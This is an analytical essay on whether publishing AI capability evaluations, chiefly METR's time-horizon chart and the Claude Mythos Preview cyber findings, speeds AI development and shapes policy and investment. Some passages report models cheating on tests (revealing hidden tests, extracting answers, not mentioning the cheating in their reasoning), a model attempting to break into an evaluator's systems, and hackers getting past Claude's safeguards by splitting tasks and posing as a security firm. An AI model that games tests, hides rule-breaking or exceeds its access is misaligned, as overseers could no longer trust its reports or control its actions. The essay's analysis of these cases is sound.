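Christiano had a second reason not to worry much about speeding up agents. He thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Programs like Auto-GPT broke a task into steps that a person could read, and at each step the model did roughly what a person would approve of. More capable agents would also let developers reach a given level of ability with a smaller, less mysterious model. Habryka disagreed at the time. He expected developers to train agents end to end, rewarding them for finishing long tasks in complicated environments, and thought this was among the worst ways to build AI that people could control. Christiano expected such training to improve agents only marginally, if at all.

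Habryka was closer to the truth. Since late 2024, the leading companies have greatly improved their models by training them on whole problems and long tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. Agents still write out much of their reasoning in readable language, as Christiano expected, but that record is incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often cheated on a test without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 could vary how much reasoning it wrote, and it rarely wrote any for the particular action that broke the rules.

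Christiano also thought that agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. This turned out to be wrong. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR could not give a reliable figure for the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

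AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. A configuration error made one of its cyber tests impossible, and the model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's own systems. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that they depend heavily on how each company trains its models.

These results undermine Christiano's case for being relaxed about faster progress on agents, but they probably strengthen his case for publishing. He had warned that careful developers could fail by underestimating their models, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned extensively about how it was being tested. A company that relied on the expectations of 2023 would have trusted its agents too much. METR and AISI corrected those expectations by publishing what they saw.

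### The slowdown that has not appeared

If early investment in agents had used up the easy gains, later progress should have been slower than it otherwise would have been, but it has not been slow. In their spring 2026 policy memo *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino put the doubling time of model performance at four months. Cotra, who had moved to METR, made forecasts for 2026 in January and soon wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that those about software engineering were "much too conservative".

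This doesn't refute the overhang argument, because progress in 2026 might have been even faster if the early investment had come later. But the conditions that made a give-back of 0.5 plausible no longer hold. Agents were neglected in 2023 and are now a main focus of the industry, and a great deal of AI investment goes into data centres and chips, for which Christiano himself expected the give-back to be negative. The give-back for a finding published now is therefore probably lower than it was in 2023.

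Later time may have become more valuable, since there are now more dangerous behaviours to study and more people studying them. Christiano predicted that as AI systems did more of the research, each later day would become more valuable, because more would get done in it, but also harder to recover. He thought these effects cancelled out.

### Whether governments responded

Christiano's argument holds only if capability evidence affects policy more than investment. In 2025 such evidence did not noticeably make US federal policy more cautious. In January President Trump ordered his officials to end the previous administration's measures on advanced AI, and in July the White House published a plan to win a race with China by removing regulation. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, dates the shift towards caution to June 2026. An order of June 2 asked developers to voluntarily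 submit their most advanced models for government review before release. Klare attributes the shift to misbehaviour by advanced models, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and what Anthropic had disclosed about Claude Mythos.

The Mythos disclosure is the best example of a dangerous-capability finding that changed policy, but the change was erratic. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how officials first considered strict controls, then settled for the voluntary order after objections from Silicon Valley. Less than two weeks later, the government banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats the delay and softening of the order as a sign of how much influence technology executives have in the White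 House.

An erratic government response could also discourage future warnings. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that a company that found a dangerous biological ability in its next model might hesitate to tell an administration that had reacted this way. They also note that no mechanism existed to compel the company to report it.

Congress seems to have paid more attention to events than to test results. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported a proposal in July to let the government shut down risky models after a cyber incident involving an OpenAI model. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that people close to a bipartisan Senate negotiation said in September that its main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. In Charlie_Guthmann's EA Forum thread, NickLaing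 had predicted in February that no test result would ever cause alarm, and that only an obvious jump in ability or a public accident would. Mythos fits this prediction only partly. Officials acted before any disaster, but after large companies with early access had warned them that the model could threaten critical infrastructure, so a score alone might not have been enough.

Tests have had a steadier influence on rules that set out in advance how to respond to a result. Many AI companies' safety policies require stronger security for a model that crosses a capability threshold. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), a talk on these policies, describes setting such thresholds as a common answer to what dangerous-capability tests are for. This is close to what Cotra had hoped for, though companies write these policies themselves. According to AEI's *Regulating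 the Frontier* (2026), three states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws on frontier models that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Soares's doubt about a workable plan remained reasonable for more than three years. The closest thing to an answer appeared in the first week of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three congressional proposals that would create a regulator to oversee the testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let a government testing centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. None of the three has passed, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

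### The case against benchmarks

Some people who once supported capability testing have changed their minds. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026) is by someone who wrote one of the tasks in METR's test suite and is now "less proud" of it. The essay argues that measurements of general ability are more useful to AI companies and their investors than to the public, which can see roughly what AI does by using it. Its main example is METR's chart of the length of tasks that agents can complete. It compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a founder of a chip company, said in 2000 that the law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies that fell behind the curve knew they were losing. A trend line for AI might set the pace of AI development in the same way, even if nobody trains a model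 on the test.

A reply to *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* on LessWrong objected that METR published the chart only in March 2025, so it can't have influenced earlier models, and that improvement with scale is more like a law of physics than a target. The first objection is correct but doesn't apply to later models. The second is weaker because companies choose how much computing power to buy, even if the relation between computing power and performance doesn't depend on anyone's wishes.

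*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* accepts that governments may benefit from such measurements. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, is more hostile. It argues that testing makes sense only if the law stops companies from deploying dangerous models, and that enthusiasm for testing has drawn people away from campaigning for such a law. It also complains that testers reverse the burden of proof, because companies can carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous, when they should have to show that their research won't kill everyone. Critics of the essay replied that relevant laws already exist in several places, including the European Union, and that testers helped get them passed. They also argued that legislators find it easier to require tests when organisations already know how to run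 them.

The complaint about the burden of proof is harder to answer. AISI states that its tests are not meant to designate any system as safe. Tests cannot do this because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, they can establish only a lower bound on a system's ability. A law that required proof of safety would need more than the existing tests.

The essay's last criticism is that testers aren't independent, because companies control their access to models and the two groups share staff and friends. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol partly supports this, since OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A company with this right could approve results that make its model look powerful and block those that make it look poorly controlled.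 In this case, however, OpenAI approved a report describing unusually frequent cheating by its model.

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* recommends tests that imply how AI ought to develop, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model. A company that competes on such a test should end up with a safer product. But a good score can be misleading. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. A later model that showed much less misbehaviour would worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

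## METR's time-horizon chart: a risk measure used by investors

METR designed its chart of task lengths, the main example in *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, as a measure of risk. METR's president, Chris Painter, said on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast (*Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that METR wanted an intuitive way to tell when people could no longer dismiss the dangers of AI by pointing to its limited abilities. The tasks come mostly from software engineering and AI research because METR is watching for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

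### How METR makes the chart

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks of very different lengths. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts as a task's length. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks without human timings.

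AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, METR fitted a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit finds h and β. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. These rates are equally far above and below 50%, so h, the agent's 50% horizon, is midway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at 60 minutes. Both rates fit a β of about 0.87. Setting p to 80% then gives a horizon of about 12 minutes, one-fifth of the 50% horizon, which is a typical ratio for real models.

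An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster.

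### Faster growth and a shortage of hard tasks

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which METR added in April 2025. If the trend continued, an AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Growth has since been faster. The table compares METR's later measurements with what a doubling every seven months from o3's figure would have produced.

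| Model | Month of METR's measurement | 50% horizon (hours) | Seven-month doubling from o3 (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 | 4.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week (40) | 12 |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from earlier in 2026, gave the same rate but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. If it doesn't slow, models will reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027.

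In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with about a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra soon found her January forecasts too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

By then METR was running out of tasks that the models couldn't do. It had enlarged its task set, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the new set as nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the new set's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" in a quote published by the newsletter Understanding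 AI. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating made the measurements even less reliable, as the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The work-week figure therefore describes tasks with a clear right answer, which are also the easiest for companies to train models on.

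METR has started to supplement the chart with other kinds of evidence. It studied internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a pilot for its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a model-training program with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

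### How investors and companies use the chart

In April 2026 the New York Times reported that Wall Street investors were studying the chart for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or tailing off. The article, which The Star reprinted as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores". It suggested that people who said the chart was holding up the global stock market might be exaggerating only slightly, but it did not name any investment made because of the chart.

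*2026*, an essay published that January by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, is more direct evidence. It told start-up founders that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents on long tasks, and it cited METR's seven-month doubling. Sequoia extended the curve to predict that by 2028 agents would reliably do work that takes an expert a day, by 2034 work that takes a year, and by 2037 work that takes a century.

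Sequoia was more careful about reliability than these dates suggest. It started from agents that could work reliably for about 30 minutes, although METR had already measured a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. The bigger problem is how far it extrapolated. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months require working with others. Nobody has defined a century-long task that an agent could attempt alone, and nobody has timed a person doing one.

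A written summary of the Odd Lots episode for investors drew a more limited conclusion, that demand for computing and power would remain strong until at least 2027 or 2028. It cited the four-month doubling time and the money already committed to data centres as signs of this. It also included at least some of the caveats, advising businesses considering buying AI agents to look at the 80% horizon and warning that benchmark scores exaggerate productivity gains.

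AI companies also publish METR's findings when they launch models. METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, in a summary that Anthropic printed in the model's system card. The same sentence gives readers an outside assessment of risk and a favourable comparison with Anthropic's previous product. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. The companies don't pay METR, but they give it free computing credits. Its funding comes mainly from philanthropic donations.

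### METR's response

Thomas Kwa, who led the original paper, listed its limitations in a METR note in January 2026. He wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it made little sense to care whether one model was 10% or 20% ahead of another. The error bars had usually been about a factor of two in each direction, which makes small differences in score a weak basis for companies to compete on.

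He also warned against applying the chart to work in general. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR would need about 300 varied tasks of each length to measure the horizon at a 99% success rate. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the work AI can take over, because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix.

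Kwa predicted that the hype machine would strip out such caveats. This had already happened in 2025. Gary Marcus complained that year, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, that social media posts were applying the results to tasks in general, which the paper had not done. A chart is easy to copy without the text that explains it, and METR's own headline about "long tasks" encouraged the broader reading.

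METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. On Odd Lots, Painter said that METR did not court investors but knew they used the chart, and that he preferred everyone to have the information rather than a select few. This is a good argument against giving the results only to companies or paying clients. It doesn't answer the concern about acceleration, because publishing the results could still attract more investment than withholding them from everyone. To justify publishing despite that risk, METR would also need Christiano's argument that better public understanding is worth some acceleration.

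### Witkin's critique

The AI researcher Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that the chart was beyond repair. Most of his objections concern the human timings. METR had 286 successful timings for the 97 tasks in its main set, or about three per task, and recruited many of the participants through its staff's professional networks. It paid them by the hour, so they could earn more by working slowly. It also offered bonuses for speed, but one of these went only to the fastest person on each task.

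The participants also knew little about the software they were working on. When METR tried some problems from its own code, its engineers solved them 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. A five-hour task on the chart might take someone familiar with the code less than an hour. Witkin added that about a third of the tasks in the collection METR drew on had public solutions, which models might have memorised. METR's published error bars did not include the uncertainty in the human timings.

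METR did not comment before Witkin's article appeared, but Kwa's note covers several of the same points without naming Witkin. Kwa conceded that there were few timings and that top engineers would be faster. He defended the growth rate, arguing that task lengths varied so widely, by a factor of roughly 10,000, that even large errors would barely change the doubling time.

A rough calculation mostly supports him. The time horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings. If METR timed the short tasks correctly but overstated the long ones by a factor of five, the real growth would be 660-fold, or 9.4 doublings, and the doubling time would be nearly nine months instead of seven. If the error were a factor of 18, the doubling time would be about 11 months, which is still rapid exponential growth.

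The recent acceleration is less certain. The horizon has grown by only a factor of about 22 since o3, so an error in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks matters much more. If METR overstated the length of week-long tasks by a factor of five compared with two-hour ones, the horizon would have doubled every nine months since April 2025, and there would be no acceleration. There is no evidence of an error that large. But most of the longer tasks in the original set had no human timings, and Kwa acknowledged a colleague's warning that METR could therefore have misjudged the acceleration in 2025.

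ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the critique by including the uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less certain, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts in which people failed made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, so at least one flaw in the timings understates the models' horizons. The analysis could not check whether stronger participants had taken the harder tasks, a pattern that could change the doubling time.

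Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, but the chart shows both as the same tenfold improvement. This weakens comparisons between earlier and later progress, but it can't explain the growth in 2026, when horizons were already well above 30 minutes.

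Witkin's objection that the tasks are unrealistic has held up better than his attack on the trend. In the original paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks, which had features such as unclear feedback or changing conditions. Kwa and colleagues had already reported, however, that performance on messy tasks was improving at a similar rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from the chart with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. An investor who uses the chart to estimate how much work AI will soon do for paying customers could therefore be badly wrong even if METR's doubling time is right.

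### The trial that encouraged sceptics

METR also produced some of the best-known evidence against AI's usefulness. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers did some of their work with AI tools and some without. The developers estimated that the tools had made them about 20% faster, but their work took 19% longer with the tools than without. The Star notes that sceptics took the result as proof that the AI coding revolution was mostly hype.

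The trial and the chart are compatible. The chart measures whether an agent can finish a self-contained task by itself. In the trial, developers also had to write instructions, wait for the AI and check its work, which could take longer than doing the job themselves. Surveys of satisfied users are also poor evidence of productivity, since these developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

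In February 2026, METR estimated that AI tools were now probably making developers about 20% faster. The November pilot found a much bigger difference, but it compared two AI models on one task, so it didn't directly measure how much faster people are with AI than without it.

The 2025 trial is good evidence that METR reports what it finds, since an organisation trying to promote AI would have had little reason to publish it. This probably makes the chart more persuasive to investors, who have reason to distrust a company's own figures. When the results are impressive, honest measurement can therefore speed up AI development more than hype can.

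### Whether the chart moved money

The New York Times wrote that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the chart's line rising. The chart probably did not cause most of this spending, because companies were already investing heavily when METR first published it. METR's staff said on Odd Lots that, by April 2026, much of the data-centre spending through 2027 and 2028 was already committed.

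Spending on AI may also raise the time horizon more than the chart raises spending. At a conference run by AI Engineer, METR's Joel Becker presented a model in which the growth of the time horizon depends on the growth of computing power. If computing power grew half as fast, the time horizon would grow more slowly and reach one month much later. Under this model, spending and the time horizon would rise together even if no investor had ever seen the chart, so their rising together is not evidence that the chart persuaded investors.

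The chart could still have had some effect. If it persuades investors to pay for more computing power, and the resulting models extend the line, the next version will be more persuasive. Venture capital is a likely place for this, because investors in young companies have few profits to examine and must guess what the technology will be able to do. But before it mentioned METR, Sequoia's essay declared that AGI had arrived, citing the latest coding agents. The chart supplied dates for a bet Sequoia already wanted to make. Across the industry, the chart probably helped investors explain their decisions more often than it changed them, though this judgment rests on very few documents.

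Comparing share prices with METR's publication dates could provide better evidence. METR often measures a model weeks after the public has heard of it. Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and METR added it to the chart on May 8. If shares in chip makers and data-centre companies rose on the first date but not the second, investors were probably responding to the model and not to METR's score. Share prices on March 3, 2026 would provide an even cleaner test, because METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements that day. The numbers changed although the models had not, so any reaction would have been to the chart itself. The 2025 trial offers another test, because investors who relied on METR should have become more cautious after it.

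Share prices would show only whether METR changed investors' expectations. To find out whether it changed how much companies built, researchers would need dated investment memos, loan applications and board papers, preferably with drafts from before and after a new measurement. A note attributing a budget increase to a newly published, higher METR score would be strong evidence that it did. If someone added the chart to a presentation after the board had approved the money, that would suggest it was only an illustration. Companies rarely release such papers voluntarily, but lawsuits sometimes force them to, which is how Microsoft's 2019 worries about Google became public.

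## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: restricted release and the charge of marketing

Unlike METR, Anthropic sells the models it warns about. Security specialists were already accusing it of using warnings as advertising five months before it announced Mythos Preview. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how hackers used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic had high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude that it worked for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making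 perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

The report left out the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that defenders use to check their networks for the same intruders. Anthropic could probably have included some, since the security firm Volexity had published such traces a month earlier in a report on other hackers who used AI. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who rated Anthropic's report "90% Flex 10% Value". It also quotes Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". The security researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

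Leaving them out made the report less useful as a warning, but it doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated the attack. Some of the details made Claude look bad. Hackers had fooled its safeguards, and it had invented passwords and claimed to have found secrets that were already public. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected an error that had made the attack sound much faster than it was. But Anthropic also made a sales argument in the announcement, saying it should keep releasing models that people could misuse in this way because the same abilities made Claude "crucial for cyber defense".

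### What Anthropic announced in April

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed these OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before the announcement.

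Anthropic's researchers gave the model a program's source code and asked it, more or less, to find a vulnerability. They had not trained it specifically for this work, and they attributed its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This suggested that any laboratory making similar improvements would soon have a similar model.

Anthropic therefore released the model only to selected users, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme included 11 outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

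For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Attackers cannot reconstruct the document from its hash. But when Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders can check some of its claims by computing the hash again and confirming that the details match what it had in April.

### Outside tests

Britain's AISI tested the model on short hacking puzzles and on simulated company networks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any puzzles at that level before April 2025. It also became the first model to complete a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

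These networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI could conclude that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but not that it could attack well-defended ones. The tests may also have understated the model's ability, because its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

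In May, AISI reported that a newer version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in three of ten. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, presented this as progress in the month since launch. But according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Glasswing's members had access to the stronger version from April 7, and some early tests had used a weaker one. The results on the first attack alone are also weak evidence of improvement. If two equally good versions, with ten attempts each, succeeded nine times in total, the newer one would lead by at least six to three about 18% of the time.

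AISI had already raised its estimate of how quickly models were improving at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the estimated doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend.

Epoch AI, a research group, distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The difference between the two models was clearest on ExploitBench, which gives models known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview achieved the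 most serious kind of exploit on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an EA Forum essay by a penetration tester.

### Whether older models could have found the same flaws

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security software, showed eight cheaper models the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight recognised the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one model fully identified the OpenBSD flaw. AISLE had also helped them a great deal. Its OpenBSD prompt told the models which operations to examine and what kind of error to consider. AISLE didn't ask them to build working exploits, and acknowledged that doing so might require a model like Mythos.

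Semgrep, another security company, tried the same two flaws with much less help. It gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and they still mostly failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. AISLE's results had evidently depended heavily on its hints. But Semgrep's test doesn't rule out that older models would have found the flaws after many more attempts. A hacker known as LiveOverflow found that small models could match large ones at finding flaws if he ran them repeatedly, though he didn't count their false alarms.

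Software maintainers had mixed results. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, expected a long list of problems and got one minor vulnerability. Other AI tools had previously found a dozen or more, though he conceded that those might have been easier to find. He called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April, more than in the previous 15 months together, and credited Mythos with finding 271 of them. Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world and does much less than a browser, so the two results are compatible. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite human researchers but said it had found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

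Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record across 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. It couldn't tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from Anthropic paying people to search. Mythos's clearest practical advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered, which saved its users time.

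The distinction between a better model and a bigger search matters more for judging Anthropic's claims about Mythos than for judging the warning. If older models could have found many of these flaws but nobody had paid to look, the announcement and the credits led people to fix problems they could have fixed earlier. A sceptic about Mythos could therefore give the warning more credit than Anthropic does in its own account.

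### The case that it was marketing

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, criticised the announcement's vague language. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a security blogger attacked the release, complaining that only about seven of the system card's nearly 250 pages dealt with security. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, reported another researcher's objection that a prominent demonstration against Firefox had required some common security features to be switched off. Such a demonstration shows skill at writing exploits, but not that the model could have attacked an ordinary Firefox user.

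The press exaggerated some of the claims. Axios wrote in May, in *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), that Anthropic had warned of "tens of thousands of bugs" when it unveiled the model, but Anthropic had said thousands in the announcement.

Anthropic's defenders replied that a company interested only in money would have sold its best model to everyone. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it wasn't offering commercially. But Anthropic gave up only some sales, temporarily, and in exchange got the attention of valuable customers. It had already set a price for members of the project once the credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Several members were among the world's richest companies, and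 the credits let them try an expensive product for free. Anthropic also said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely.

The confirmed flaws are a better reply to the charge of marketing. Security experts had reason to distrust Anthropic. In 2024, Anthropic's security chief claimed that an earlier Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities, but an outside researcher showed that the model had apparently invented the bug in the chief's example. In 2026, maintainers who had no reason to flatter Anthropic were fixing real bugs. David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI and had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the year before, also thought the threat had to be taken seriously. His opinion isn't technical evidence, but he had been one of the people least inclined to believe Anthropic.

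Many on both sides had an interest in the answer. Sam Altman, who called the presentation "fear-based marketing", ran Anthropic's main competitor. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who dismissed Mythos as hype, cited research by AISLE, which he apparently advises, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* Palo Alto Networks, which reported that the latest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, sells security products and was a partner in the project.

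In the announcement, Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a variety of programming tests. This is hard to defend as a warning, because maintainers could fix their software without knowing it. The security claims were largely true and served a protective purpose, but Anthropic published them together with this ordinary product comparison.

### What rivals, customers and governments did

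OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as the announcement. Training a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-5.5 in response, but it could still have changed how it marketed the model. By mid-May it also had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. Axios reported that outside tests suggested this version was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch AI thinks some early comparisons looked close because they used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

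In June, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the updated model beat Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer model, on important benchmarks. If the rivalry over Mythos did any harm at OpenAI, it was probably by encouraging the company to loosen the model's restrictions. But security professionals also had good reasons to want a model that refused fewer legitimate requests.

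The Chinese developer Z.ai had more time to respond. On August 14, just over four months after the Mythos announcement, it presented GLM-5.3, a model it had given specific training in finding vulnerabilities, by letting it practise. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) gives its score as 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. Anthropic had used the same benchmark in April to show how far Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai presented its launch as a challenge to Mythos and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too.

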